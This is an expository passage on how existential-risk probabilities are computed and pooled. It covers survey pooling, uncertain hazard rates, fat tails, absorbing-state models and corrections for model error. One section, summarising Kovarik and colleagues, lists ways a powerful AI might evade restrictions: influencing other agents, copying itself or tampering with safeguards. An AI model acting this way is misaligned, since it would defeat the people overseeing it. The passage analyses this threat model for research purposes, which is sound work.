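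Bates concluded from these results that the best estimate of the risk is about 1.6%, and that the risk is more likely than not below 3%. The 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds. The arithmetic mean of the same 5,000 results is 9.65%, six times as high.

### Arithmetic or geometric pooling

To take a geometric mean of odds, we convert each probability *p* into odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiply the odds for all *n* probabilities together, take the *n*th root, and convert the result back:

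$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/n}$$

For example, probabilities of 1% and 50% correspond to odds of 1 to 99 and 1 to 1. The geometric mean of these odds is about 1 to 10, or a probability of 9.1%. The arithmetic mean of the two probabilities is 25.5%.

Readers of the essay objected that if each result describes a world we might live in, the probability of catastrophe is the arithmetic mean over those worlds. This is the general formula for a model-implied probability, and we can test it with two urns. In the first, 1 ball in 100 is black, and in the second, 50 in 100 are. We toss a fair coin to choose an urn and then draw one ball. Over many repetitions, the ball is black 25.5% of the time, which matches the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean of the odds gives 9.1%, and someone who sold bets on black at prices based on that figure would lose money. If the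 first urn had no black balls, the geometric mean would be 0%, although a quarter of the draws would still be black.

Bates's own results support the objection. The 5% of simulations with a risk of 50% or higher contribute at least 2.5 percentage points to the total. So if the simulations are possible worlds, 1.6% is too low, even with zero risk in all the other worlds.

Bates replied that the numbers started as people's forecasts, and that the geometric mean of odds is a sensible default for pooling forecasts. The arithmetic mean, by contrast, barely distinguishes a forecast of 99% from one of 99.99%, although the second implies a chance of being wrong that is a hundred times smaller. With the geometric mean, if new evidence leads every forecaster to multiply their odds by the same factor, the pooled odds change by that factor too, so the group gets the same result whether it pools first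 or updates first. One reader cited two large comparisons with real forecasts in which the geometric mean had outperformed the arithmetic mean.

These reasons apply to several people's considered judgements about the same question. But the 5,000 forecasts in the simulation are settings of a model's parameters, not judgements anyone made. Most combine one respondent's view of alignment with another's view of whether people could contain a misaligned AGI. The average over parameter settings should be arithmetic. Bates only weakly preferred the geometric mean and put more weight on the distribution of results than on either average.

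When the steps are sampled independently, the average of their product equals the product of their averages, however widely the answers to each step vary. Uncertainty about the inputs therefore doesn't change the arithmetic mean, so the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% also gives the wrong impression of its effect. When a reader asked, Bates multiplied the arithmetic mean answers for the six steps and got 9.74%, almost the same as the simulation's 9.65%. The original 18.7% was higher because Bates had averaged the answers to each step by their odds, which gives a lot of weight to answers close to 100%.

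Assuming that the answers were independent lowered the average. Another reader imagined one forecaster who gives each of the six steps 10%, for a total risk of one in a million, and another who gives each step 99%, for a total risk of 94%. If we think both are equally likely to be right, the risk is 47%. If we mix their answers at random, as the simulation does, the average falls to 2.6%, because most combinations include several answers of 10%. Bates's respondents were less extreme, but when Bates kept each person's six answers together, the arithmetic mean rose from 9.65% to 17.3% and the geometric mean from 1.6% to 2.3%.

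The geometric mean was also sensitive to a few extreme answers, rising to about 7% when Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each step. The same answers to the six steps can yield probabilities from 1.6% to 18.7%, depending on how someone combines them.

The other conclusion, that the risk is more likely than not below 3%, describes the median of the simulated results and is compatible with an average of 9.65%. The results are hard to read as a distribution of worlds, because the spread comes from disagreement between respondents. A respondent who answered 50% to the fifth step could have meant that the outcome depends on chance or that they didn't know, and the survey can't show which. Bates recommends more research into containment, because its findings would do the most to show whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world. That advice is good only to the extent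 that the survey answers express ignorance rather than chance.

### An unknown hazard repeated every year

A yearly hazard behaves differently from a chain of independent steps because the same unknown rate applies every year. Suppose a civilisation faces a constant, continuous extinction rate *h* and nothing else can happen to it. Its probability of surviving *T* years is then e to the power −*hT*. At a known hazard of 1% a year, this is 36.8% for a century and 0.0045% for a thousand years.

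Now suppose the modeller doesn't know *h* and gives it an exponential distribution with mean *m*. The density is highest at zero and declines steadily as the hazard increases. Averaging the survival probability over this distribution gives

$$P(\text{survive } T \text{ years})=\int_0^\infty e^{-hT}\,\frac{1}{m}e^{-h/m}\,dh=\frac{1}{1+mT}$$

With *m* at 1%, the chance of survival is 50% over a century and 9.1% over a thousand years. The average hazard is the same as before, but the chance of surviving a thousand years is about 2,000 times higher.

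The difference comes from the possibility that the hazard is very low. The modeller gave less than a 10% probability to hazards below 0.1% a year, but those hazards account for two thirds of the probability of surviving a thousand years. A civilisation facing a high hazard will almost certainly be gone by then, so whether the hazard is 2% or 5% a year hardly affects the average.

A modeller who knew only that the civilisation had survived would lower her estimate of the hazard. The expected hazard falls to *m*/(1 + *mT*), which is 0.5% after a century and about 0.09% after a thousand years. It falls because she has learned that the hazard was probably low all along. The hazard itself hasn't changed, so the lower estimate is no evidence that civilisation becomes safer as it ages.

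### Hazards close to zero

The chance of surviving into the distant future depends almost entirely on how much probability the modeller gives to hazards near zero. For example, if the hazard follows a gamma distribution (a family that includes the exponential) with shape *k* and mean *m*, the probability of surviving *T* years is (1 + *mT*/*k*) to the power −*k*. For a given mean, a lower *k* puts more probability on hazards near zero. All the distributions in the table have a mean hazard of 1% a year.

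| Distribution of the hazard | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be 1% | 37% | 0.0045% | Effectively 0% |
| Gamma, *k* = 2 | 44% | 2.8% | 0.04% |
| Exponential (*k* = 1) | 50% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| Gamma, *k* = ½ | 58% | 22% | 7.1% |
| Exponential above a minimum of 0.1% | 48% | 3.7% | 0.00005% |

Over a century, the answers range from 37% to 58%, a modest disagreement for this subject. Over 10,000 years, even the two exponential rows differ by a factor of about 20,000, although their only difference in assumptions is whether the hazard can be below 0.1% a year. If the modeller instead gave a 5% probability to a hazard of exactly zero, the probability of survival could never fall below 5% over any period.

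It is hard to see what evidence could settle how large the annual hazard is. A civilisation with a hazard of 0.01% a year has a 90% chance of surviving for a thousand years, and one with a hazard of 0.001% has a 99% chance, so a thousand years of survival is only weak evidence for the lower hazard. Yet over 100,000 years their chances of survival are 0.0045% and 37%. For very long periods, a modeller's survival probability mostly reflects what she assumed about hazards too small to detect.

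### Waiting times with an infinite average

The exponential distribution also makes the average time until extinction infinite, even though every positive hazard makes extinction certain eventually. The average is the total of the survival probability, 1/(1 + *mT*), over all future years, and that probability declines too slowly for the total to be finite.

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result about a different event in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*. They study an "explosion", in which AI does the research that improves AI and its capability becomes infinite in a finite time. This definition comes from an idealised growth model, and they don't expect capability to become literally infinite. In their version of the model, improvements arrive at random, at a rate proportional to current capability raised to the power ε. An explosion is certain if ε is positive and never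 happens if ε is zero or negative.

When ε is known and positive, very long waits are exponentially unlikely. But if ε is uncertain and its density at zero is positive, the probability of waiting longer than *t* eventually declines only in proportion to 1/*t*, even assuming that an explosion will happen. In the version of the model without randomness, the wait is 1/(ε*g*), where *g* is the current growth rate of capability, not the prosperity rate of the two-rate model. The wait is therefore longer than *t* only if ε is between zero and 1/(*gt*). When *t* is large, this interval is narrow, so its probability is roughly its width times the density at zero. Doubling *t* halves the width and so roughly halves the probability.

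Li and colleagues illustrate this with a distribution for the returns to AI research that matches a published 90% interval. It gives a 74% probability that ε is positive. If ε is positive, the median wait is 17.3 months, with a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7.4% chance of waiting more than ten. The mean wait is infinite. They don't present these figures as forecasts of AI development, and an explosion of this kind is a change in the speed of progress, not an extinction. More generally, averaging probabilities always gives a number between 0 and 1, but waiting times have no upper limit, so a small chance that a parameter is near its critical value can make the average wait useless as a summary.

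### Infinite expected losses

In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman made a related argument, which he called the dismal theorem, about losses from climate change. He considered how much consumption might grow or shrink between now and a distant date, and assumed that we don't know how widely the possible outcomes vary.

If growth has a normal distribution with a known standard deviation, the probability of an outcome more than five standard deviations below the mean is about 1 in 3.5 million. If we know the mean but have to estimate the standard deviation from ten past observations, starting with a log-uniform prior, the probability of an outcome more than five estimated standard deviations below the mean is about 1 in 3,700. Averaging over the possible standard deviations replaces the thin tail of the normal distribution with a fat one, where probabilities decline only as a power of the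 distance from the mean.

Weitzman combined this with a common assumption in economics, that an extra unit of consumption is worth more to people the poorer they are, and that its value rises without limit as their consumption approaches zero. For example, halving everyone's consumption might quadruple the value of an extra unit. Further along the fat tail, that value rises faster than the probability falls, so the expected value of one guaranteed unit of future consumption is infinite. Taken literally, this means society should give up almost everything it has today to secure that unit.

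Weitzman did not recommend this. He made the expected value finite by limiting how much the loss of civilisation could count, but warned that the results of a cost-benefit analysis might then depend mainly on that limit and on the shape of the tail, both of which we know little about.

William Nordhaus, who developed some of the best-known economic models of climate change, agreed that the choice of distribution can be very important. But he argued that the dismal theorem holds only under narrow conditions. The tail must be fat enough, and the value of an extra unit of consumption must rise without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with such values would pay almost any amount to remove even a tiny chance of losing all its consumption, and real societies don't behave that way. He also pointed out that people can learn about a dangerous parameter and change course before the worst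 outcomes arrive, though this helps only if the warning comes early enough.

Nordhaus seems right that ignorance about a parameter can make an expected loss infinite only if we assume that losses have no limit. If we count extinction as an enormous but finite loss, its contribution to the expected loss is the size of that loss times the arithmetic mean of its probability. But a modeller who enters only her best estimate of the standard deviation would still put the chance of an extreme outcome at 1 in 3.5 million instead of 1 in 3,700. She would understate it almost a thousandfold, whatever value she places on consumption.

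## Choosing what the model tracks and where extinction and prosperity begin

A model can give probabilities only for futures that its state variables can describe. The two-rate model does not track population, for instance, so it cannot distinguish a catastrophe that kills half of humanity from an uneventful year. The modeller must also decide which end states count as ruin and which as prosperity. Two modellers who define these differently can report very different odds from identical simulations.

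### Population, forest and technology

Bologna and Aquino (2020), in *Deforestation and world population sustainability*, put the chance that civilisation avoids a "catastrophic collapse" below 10%, even on their most optimistic assumptions. Their model has three state variables: the human population *N*, the forest area *R* and the level of technology *T*, which they measure by energy consumption. Population and forest follow two equations:

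$$\frac{dN}{dt}=rN\left(1-\frac{N}{\beta R}\right),\qquad \frac{dR}{dt}=r'R\left(1-\frac{R}{R_c}\right)-a_0NR$$

A small population grows by 1% a year (*r*), and growth slows as the population approaches a ceiling of β people per square kilometre of forest. Forest regrows by at most 0.1% a year (*r*′) towards its original 60 million square kilometres (*R*<sub>c</sub>), while each person clears a constant fraction of what remains (*a*<sub>0</sub>). The population grows until the shrinking forest can no longer support it, and then falls. Bologna and Aquino call the population's peak the "no-return point".

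Technology is the only random part of the model. It doubles every two years during spells of growth that last four years on average, with about a year of stagnation between them. A run succeeds if energy consumption rises from today's 10<sup>13</sup> watts to 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts, the entire output of the Sun, before the population peaks. Bologna and Aquino assume that a civilisation with that much energy could replace its forests, but do not specify how. The probability they report is the share of 10,000 runs that succeed.

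The answer depends heavily on β. Dividing an estimated maximum population of 10 billion by the original forest area gives about 170 people per square kilometre, while fitting the equation to recent population growth gives 700 to 900. The figure of less than 10% assumes a β of 700. At 170, which the paper describes as more realistic, technology would have to double about every five and a half months for any run to succeed. But 170 is hard to reconcile with the paper's own data, because the remaining 40 million square kilometres of forest would then support only 6.8 billion people. The current population, given as 7.5 billion, should already be falling.

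At a β of 700, technology takes about as long to reach the limit as the population takes to peak. Technology reaches the limit after 91 years of growth, or about 114 years with the interruptions, plus or minus seven. (Bologna and Aquino also give an average of 180 years, from a formula that assumes equal time in growth and stagnation.) In the equations, a population starting at 7.5 billion peaks after about 100 years, so in most runs technology reaches the limit a little too late.

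A modest delay to the peak is enough to reverse the result. In *Effect of decreasing population growth-rate on deforestation and population sustainability*, Aquino and Bologna (2021) let *r* fall by 1.7% a year, in line with population data since 1960. Fewer people then clear less forest, and the peak comes roughly 20 years later. The chance of avoiding collapse rises from 10–20% to more than 90%, although it stays very low if β is below 600.

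The doubling time for technology is also questionable because it comes from Moore's law, which describes the number of transistors on a computer chip, but the model applies it to energy consumption. If energy consumption grew by 2% a year, it would take nearly 1,600 years to reach the Sun's output, and no run would succeed.

Making forest the key resource rules out most of the ways people might avoid the collapse. Technology does not appear in the equations for population and forest, so better farming and timber substitutes make no difference until civilisation reaches the limit, when the problem disappears at once. The model also assumes that each person clears forest at the 2000–2012 rate forever. It leaves out wars, pandemics and every other danger unrelated to forests, so the 10% could be too high as well as too low.

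Failure in this model does not mean extinction either. With a β of 700 and the other published values, the modeled population eventually settles at about one billion. Such a fall, from more than 10 billion, would be the worst disaster in history, but it would leave about as many people as were alive in 1800.

### Models that allow recovery

Bologna and Aquino end a run when civilisation collapses, whereas in Blanco and colleagues' model of ten futures a collapse only starts a dormant period. Seven of the ten scenarios collapse in every one of their 200 runs, so a modeller who counted any collapse as ruin would report a 100% probability of ruin for each. Yet the duty cycle, the share of time that civilisation is technologically active, ranges from 38% to 91% across those seven scenarios. The 91% figure is for a future of aggressive technological expansion, in which the first collapse comes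 after 689 years on average.

The lowest duty cycle, 0.38, belongs to "Living with the Land", described as a low-impact, ecologically constrained society. Its stock of 600 units shrinks by 2.5 a year and lasts 240 years. After each collapse, society lies dormant for about a century and restarts with 60 units, enough for 24 years. No other scenario uses up its stock so quickly, which is odd for a low-impact society and suggests that the parameters do not always fit the scenario descriptions. The two scenarios with a duty cycle of 1.00 have no depletion and no hazard, so no random draw could make them collapse.

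The model also defines "technologically active" loosely, counting civilisation as active whenever its stock of resources is above zero. Nothing in the equations depends on the level of technology, so after recovering from a collapse, a society that lost four fifths of its technology scores as well as one that lost none.

*Two tools for rethinking existential risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, presents two calculators that start in a "time of perils", when civilisation has the technology to destroy itself but no self-sustaining settlements elsewhere. From there it can go extinct, fall back to industrial or preindustrial technology, or spread to other planets and eventually other stars. A civilisation that falls back can recover and enter a new time of perils. Only extinction and spreading to other stars are permanent.

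The user enters the probabilities of moving between these states, and the calculators give the probability of ever becoming interstellar. The table shows results from the essay's author and from David Denkenberger, who co-founded ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after global catastrophes.

| Starting state | Simple calculator | Full calculator, pessimistic | Full calculator, optimistic | Full calculator, Denkenberger |
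|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current time of perils | 52% | 38% | 70% | 62% |
| Preindustrial, after a collapse | 23% | 22% | 59% | 45% |
| Industrial, after a collapse | 27% | 25% | 69% | 57% |
| Multiplanetary | 78% | 57% | 72% | 73% |

In the simple calculator, falling back to preindustrial technology lowers the chance of becoming interstellar from 52% to 23%. If that is the only outcome that matters, the fall is about 56% as bad as extinction, or 17% as bad with the optimistic inputs. The same event would count as no change in the two-rate model and as failure in Bologna and Aquino's model.

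The author admits that the inputs are guesses. The calculators also have no separate state for the period after artificial general intelligence arrives, although the author expects its arrival to lead quickly to extinction, lasting security or business as usual with a powerful new tool.

### What counts as ruin

Sienicki and Sienicki define their three endpoints by what humanity permanently loses. None of the three covers low-value survival, in which people survive and govern themselves but their lives go badly, or much less well than they could. A modeller who cares about welfare would need to add it.

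| Outcome | Permanent loss | What may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Biological extinction | Every living human | Other species and machines |
| Irreversible civilisational collapse | The capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation | A human population |
| Permanent disempowerment | Meaningful human influence over civilisation's course, and any realistic way to regain it | Large, healthy and prosperous populations |
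| Low-value survival | Most of the good that human lives could contain | Population, institutions and self-government |

No single state variable can distinguish all four. Population would show extinction, but it could be the same in a flourishing society and a disempowered one. An index of material prosperity would also miss disempowerment, since people could be rich and have no say in their future.

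Evidence for one outcome is not necessarily evidence for another. A disaster that destroyed every government on Earth would cause extinction only if something also killed the survivors in remote places. Sienicki and Sienicki also ask for separate evidence that a loss is permanent, because failing to recover by a certain date does not show that recovery is impossible. A simulation that stops after 1,000 years therefore cannot establish by itself that a collapse is irreversible. The modeller has to assume this or explain why nobody could rebuild later.

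The outcomes can also overlap, so adding their probabilities may count some futures twice. Suppose a model gives 5% for extinction, 8% for irreversible collapse and 15% for permanent disempowerment. The probability of at least one of them is 28% if no two occur together, which a forecaster who reports only "28% doom" has assumed. It is 15% if every future with extinction or collapse also involves disempowerment.

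Even with one variable and no overlap, the probability of ruin can depend heavily on where the modeller draws the line. In the welfare index example, she counted values below −1 as ruin, which gave 2.3%. If she keeps the same forecast but moves the line to −0.5, the probability rises to 6.7%. If zero is the point at which lives stop being worth living, and she counts everything below it as ruin, the same forecast gives 15.9%.

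### Two peaks or a broad middle

The welfare index's probability distribution has a single peak, and in the original version about 82% of the probability lies between ruin and prosperity. Many people who write about AI expect almost the opposite. *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution of future value*, a short personal essay, describes a simplified story common on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk. In this story, someone builds an extremely powerful AI. If nobody has solved the problem of giving it the right goals, everyone dies, and if somebody has, the result is close to utopia. On this view, most of the probability is near 0% or 100% of the value the future could have.

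One argument for the two peaks is that the states between them may not last, because over a long enough period a civilisation either dies out or reduces its risk of extinction to a negligible level. A civilisation confined to one planet with a 10% risk of extinction per century has a 35% chance of surviving 1,000 years and almost no chance of surviving 10,000. Spreading to other settlements may make it much harder to destroy. *Two tools for rethinking existential risk* suggests that the risk might fall by a constant proportion with each additional settlement, by as much as half if disasters strike settlements independently. If the civilisation adds one settlement per century and its 10% risk halves each time, its chance of surviving forever is about 81%.

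Another argument depends on how we measure value. The same essay assumes that an interstellar civilisation would achieve some enormous value *V*, and that the value of any other outcome is negligible by comparison. The author roughly estimates that settling other galaxies would give us 10<sup>35</sup> times more of whatever we value than staying on Earth. On that scale, a billion years of peace and happiness on Earth would be indistinguishable from extinction next year. People who agree completely about what is likely to happen could therefore disagree about whether the distribution has two peaks.

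The essay against two peaks argues that the future will look more like the present, a compromise between many parties. It argues that AI capabilities will probably grow gradually, so that weaker systems will have already changed the world and made it more resilient by the time anyone builds one that could disempower humanity. AI could be superhuman at mathematics and science without being superhuman at everything else. Giving AI acceptable goals may be fairly easy, but people may never agree to pursue anything as ambitious as utopia. Humans and AI systems may also find it easier to trade with each other than many people suppose.

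These are reasonable grounds for expecting mixed outcomes over the next century or so, although the essay gives no percentages. They are weaker grounds for predicting where civilisation ends up, because compromises can break down. A broad middle in the very long run would require partly good futures to be stable, for example because institutions that share power also prevent anyone from taking all of it. The case for two peaks likewise needs a reason to think the good future is stable, and the falling risk per settlement is only a conjecture.

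### How absorbing states create two peaks

A model can produce two peaks whether or not either argument for them is right. The relevant idea is an absorbing state, which a model never leaves once it has entered it. Ismam, in *Existential risk modelling with continuous time Markov chains*, explains this with a model of hospital patients, who can move back and forth between healthy and sick but cannot leave the absorbing state, death.

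In the two-rate model, extinction and secure prosperity are both absorbing, meaning that neither state can be left once entered. For any positive *h* and *g*, the probability of being unsettled shrinks towards zero. The long-run result therefore always has two peaks, one at extinction and one at secure prosperity, whatever distribution the modeller chooses over positive rates.

We can add a third absorbing state, permanent stagnation, which civilisation enters at a yearly rate *s*. The probability of extinction becomes *h*/(*h* + *g* + *s*). If the yearly rates are 1% for extinction (*h*), 3% for prosperity (*g*) and 2% for stagnation, civilisation has a 17% chance of ending in extinction, a 50% chance of prosperity and a 33% chance of stagnation. Without the stagnation state, the chance of extinction would be 25%. Adding it lowers that chance, even though the yearly risk is the same, because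 some civilisations that would have gone extinct now stagnate first.

We can also remove an absorbing state by making prosperity impermanent. Suppose prosperity fails once in 10,000 years on average and returns civilisation to the unsettled state. Extinction is then the only permanent outcome, so its eventual probability is 100%. The probability rises slowly, to about 42% after 10,000 years and 94% after 100,000. Over a century, this model and the original give almost identical odds, so we could hardly tell from a century of observations which is right.

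Ismam's model of existential risk has only bad absorbing states. It converts the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for eleven kinds of catastrophe into yearly rates. The rates for nuclear war, climate change and AI vary over time, and the other eight, including those for asteroids and engineered pandemics, are constant. The total risk is 17.8% over the next century, and the average time until catastrophe is 194 years. The average is finite because the model has no equivalent of secure prosperity and keeps some risks constant after the first century. If humanity had any chance of reaching permanent safety, the average wait would be infinite.

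### What an informative model needs

A modeller who wants to improve a model has to decide which missing features to add. Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024), in *Extinction Risks from AI*, propose a method and illustrate it with a rocket. Alice has pointed her rocket straight at the Moon, and Bob says it will miss because the Moon will have moved by the time it arrives. A model can test Bob's argument without being accurate in every respect, but it must include the rocket's direction, the Moon's movement and the journey time, since his argument relies on all three.

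They apply the method to the hypothesis that almost any goal, pursued to the extreme by a sufficiently powerful AI, would lead to human extinction. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true. The argument they examine has four steps: people cannot specify their values perfectly; an AI with a slightly wrong goal has reason to take apart its surroundings for resources; humans depend on those surroundings to survive; and a powerful enough AI can get around any restrictions placed on it.

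Kovarik and colleagues conclude that a model needs at least the following features to test this argument:

- Things that people care about, such as happiness or being alive, cannot be basic labels in the model. A model in which the AI chooses between actions called "help" and "harm" fails this condition.
- The AI can modify or dismantle almost anything in its environment.
- Some outcomes represent human extinction.
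- The AI has at least one way around restrictions. It might influence other agents, copy itself, tamper with restrictions that exist inside its environment, or exploit something its designers did not know about.
- The modeller has made a serious attempt to represent reality. Someone who makes up a number for the speed of the Moon has not.

The two-rate model fails the first condition because it represents extinction only as a label with a yearly rate attached. We can use it to work out what follows if *h* is 1%, but not to test an argument about why *h* should be 1%. Even Lo and Zhao's model, which does follow human and AI populations, classifies each copy of the AI as aligned or self-directed from the start.

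Other arguments would need different lists of conditions. For example, Bologna and Aquino claim that people will run out of forest before technology can save them. A model that tests this claim should let technology change how much forest people need, but theirs does not.

Kovarik and colleagues add that a rigorous proof also requires experts to work out the AI's best strategies and show that they are close to optimal. Experts can do this for simple games and some versions of poker, but not for the real world, which satisfies all the other conditions. Each feature on the list makes a model harder to analyse, and Kovarik and colleagues' examples with most of the features all fail this requirement. Experiments with powerful AI could supply other evidence, but they might cause the disaster they are meant to investigate. Current scientific methods could therefore be unable to show whether AI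 threatens human extinction.

Kovarik and colleagues argue that the conditions make analysis harder, but they do not rule out a manageable model that meets them all. They suggest splitting the question into smaller problems and studying each with a simpler model. Such models could test individual steps of the argument, but researchers would still have to combine the results to get a probability of extinction.

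### More variables, more unknowns

Adding features to a model also adds unknown parameters. If each state variable can affect each of the others, two variables have two possible effects, three have six, and ten have 90. The fuller time-of-perils calculator has around 65 required parameters. Some of them control how later civilisations differ from ours, for example because we have already burned most of the fossil fuels. In a basic Markov model, the chance of moving to another state depends only on the current state, so the calculator needs a new set of states for each successive civilisation to include such differences.

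The extra detail did not make the answer more certain. The author's pessimistic and optimistic inputs gave 38% and 70%, on either side of the simple calculator's 52%. Small errors can also compound across many parameters. If success requires ten independent steps, each with a 95% chance, the overall chance is 60%. If the modeller instead guesses 90% for each step, the estimate falls to 35%.

The full calculator can also take several minutes to produce one estimate, so the author considers Monte Carlo simulation effectively impossible for most users. They can enter 65 best guesses but can't easily average over their uncertainty about those guesses, as they could with a much cruder model.

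Yet uncertainty about a variable remains when a model leaves it out. The omission usually amounts to fixing some parameter, often at zero, with complete confidence. Bologna and Aquino, for example, assumed that technology has no effect on deforestation. When they later let population growth slow, they added only one parameter, for which they had decades of data, and this raised their most optimistic result from 10–20% to more than 90%.

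An extra variable is most worth including when it could change the outcome of many runs and there is some evidence about how it behaves. If there is no such evidence, the modeller can still run the model with and without the variable and publish both results. Suppose the two-rate model gives a 25% chance of extinction without permanent stagnation and 17% with it. Readers can see from the two numbers how much the estimate depends on whether stagnation can last, which an average would not show.

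## Why the model's probability is not the probability all things considered

A forecaster can define extinction and prosperity carefully, defend every parameter distribution and still build the wrong model. Her calculation gives the probability of extinction if the model is sound, but her own probability must also account for the possibility that it isn't. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) sets out the arithmetic for this. The paper deals with scientific reports that assign tiny probabilities to global disasters, but the same arithmetic applies to any calculated risk.

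### Adding the chance of error

Let *X* mean that the catastrophe happens, *A* that the argument behind the estimate is sound, and ¬*A* that it is unsound. Then

$$P(X)=P(A)\,P(X\mid A)+P(\neg A)\,P(X\mid \neg A)$$

The equation follows from the rules of probability, so people can only disagree about the numbers they put into it.

Suppose a model gives a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe. A forecaster thinks there is a 1% chance that the model contains a serious error, and that the risk would be 1% if it did. The model's figure contributes just under one in a million to her total, and the possibility of error contributes 1% of 1%, or one in 10,000. Her all-things-considered probability is therefore about one in 10,000, a hundred times the model's figure. If the catastrophe did happen, the model would almost certainly have contained a serious error.

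Suppose a model gives a 2% risk of extinction, a forecaster has 30% confidence in the model, and she thinks the risk is 20% if it is wrong. The total risk is 0.3 × 2% + 0.7 × 20%, or 14.6%. About 96% of that comes from the case where the model is wrong. If better parameter estimates lowered the model's figure from 2% to 1%, the total would fall only to 14.3%.

Ord and colleagues thought that correcting for possible flaws in the argument matters mainly when the calculated risk is very low, and that it might change a 10% risk only to 10.001%. They were considering arguments with perhaps a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw. It is hard to see how anyone could be that confident in a model of civilisation's future, and with less confidence the correction can be large at any level of risk.

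Allowing for the chance that a model is wrong can lower the probability of catastrophe as well as raise it. Ord and colleagues accept this in general, but point out that when an estimate is close to zero, almost any alternative is higher. The reverse holds for estimates close to 100%. Bologna and Aquino's deforestation model, for example, put the chance of collapse at 90% or more. Someone who has 20% confidence in a 90% estimate, and otherwise thinks the risk is 10%, should put the overall risk at 26%.

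### How arguments fail

Ord and colleagues divide the possible failures into the background theory, the model built from it, and the calculations. A theory or model need not be exactly true, only accurate enough for the purpose. If the correctness of the calculations doesn't depend on the rest, the probability that the whole argument is sound is

$$P(A)=P(T)\,P(M\mid T)\,P(C)$$

where *T* means that the theory is adequate, *M* that the model is, and *C* that the calculations are correct.

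Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His theory was wrong because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the theory but left one reaction out of their model. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In 1999, NASA lost a Mars probe because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

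In the two-rate model, a calculation error is unlikely because the whole calculation is *h*/(*h* + *g*). We can be much less sure that the model has the right form. With the same extinction rate, adding permanent stagnation lowered the eventual probability of extinction from 25% to 17%, and letting prosperity fail once in 10,000 years raised it to 100%.

Confidence in a model must also include confidence in its parameter distributions, because the odds can depend heavily on them. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that laboratory research on influenza causes a pandemic. Both used the same toy model, but they differed by more than seven orders of magnitude, so at least one was very wrong even if the model's form was right.

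Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as leading journals do, and use it as a rough guide to how often published science contains major errors. Many flawed papers would still escape retraction. Longer arguments also have more places for errors. One safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator at Brookhaven in the United States, took about 30 steps to conclude that the yearly risk of destroying the Earth was below two in a billion. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the analysis had a 0.3% chance of being flawed.

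A forecaster should not treat an error in a safety argument as if it made disaster likely. When the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in its safety case. The case relied on the Earth's survival so far, which is weaker evidence than it seems because people could only ever find themselves on a planet that had survived. After correcting for this, they still put the risk below one in a trillion a year, so the conclusion was apparently right even though the argument was unsound.

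### Why more runs don't help

Write *m* for the model's probability, *w* for the forecaster's confidence in the model, and *q* for the probability of extinction if the model is wrong. Her total is *wm* + (1 − *w*)*q*. Even if she has no idea what *q* is, it must lie between 0 and 1, so

$$wm\;\le\;P(X)\;\le\;wm+1-w$$

For a model that gives 2%, the limits are as follows.

| Confidence in the model | Lowest possible total | Highest possible total |
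|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.6% | 70.6% |
| 70% | 1.4% | 31.4% |
| 90% | 1.8% | 11.8% |
| 99% | 2.0% | 3.0% |

The range is 1 − *w* wide, whatever the model's answer. Running more simulations doesn't narrow it, because every run uses the same equations and repeats any mistake in them. With 10,000 runs, the 2% has a sampling error of about 0.14 percentage points. A million runs would reduce that to 0.014, but at 30% confidence in the model, the range would still be 70 points wide.

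To narrow the range, the forecaster needs evidence that the model is adequate, which would raise *w*, or a reason to rule out extreme values of *q*. For instance, if she could defend a *q* between 5% and 40%, her total would lie between 4.1% and 28.6% without changing the model.

### Guessing the risk outside the model

A modeller might object that *q* is a guess. No simulation produces it, and it seems perverse to let a made-up number determine the answer after months of careful work on the 2%.

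But leaving *q* out is also a guess. The total *wm* + (1 − *w*)*q* equals *m* only if *w* is 1 or *q* equals *m*. A forecaster who adopts the model's 2% as her own probability therefore assumes that the model can't be wrong, or that if it is wrong, the risk is 2% anyway. Neither assumption comes from the simulation, and both seem less plausible than most of the guesses about *q* she was trying to avoid.

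*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes a similar reply about risk management in general. The probabilities that decision makers need are often imprecise and contested, and experts have to estimate them using qualitative judgement. When doing nothing is one of the options, people can't put off the choice until they have better numbers.

The forecaster can also improve on an arbitrary *q* by asking how the model is likely to be wrong. Suppose that, of the 70% she puts on error, 30 points are for an omitted danger, which she thinks would make the risk 40%, and 40 points are for an omitted safeguard, which she thinks would make it 5%. These contribute 12 and 2 percentage points, which add up to the 14% in the example above. The inputs are still judgements, but a critic can now argue about particular dangers and safeguards.

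Ord and colleagues also work backwards from an acceptable level of risk, which avoids choosing a value for *q*. Their example is the Large Hadron Collider, which some people feared might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Suppose society would accept 1,000 expected deaths from running it. With 6.5 billion people at stake, the total risk would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If there is a one in 10,000 chance that the safety argument is flawed, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues saw no argument for a figure that low and asked for further analysis.

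For the same reason, extremely small estimates are uninformative. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a physicist who assessed the LHC spoke of a probability of disaster below 1 in 10<sup>40</sup>. Nobody can be that sure of an argument, so the overall probability depends almost entirely on how likely the argument is to be wrong and how likely disaster would be if it were.

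Taken too far, this argument could rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that without a plausible mechanism, holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. They also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and people should accept safety reports at face value, a risk estimate of one in a billion that their argument would raise to one in a million should still rise to about one in 10 million.

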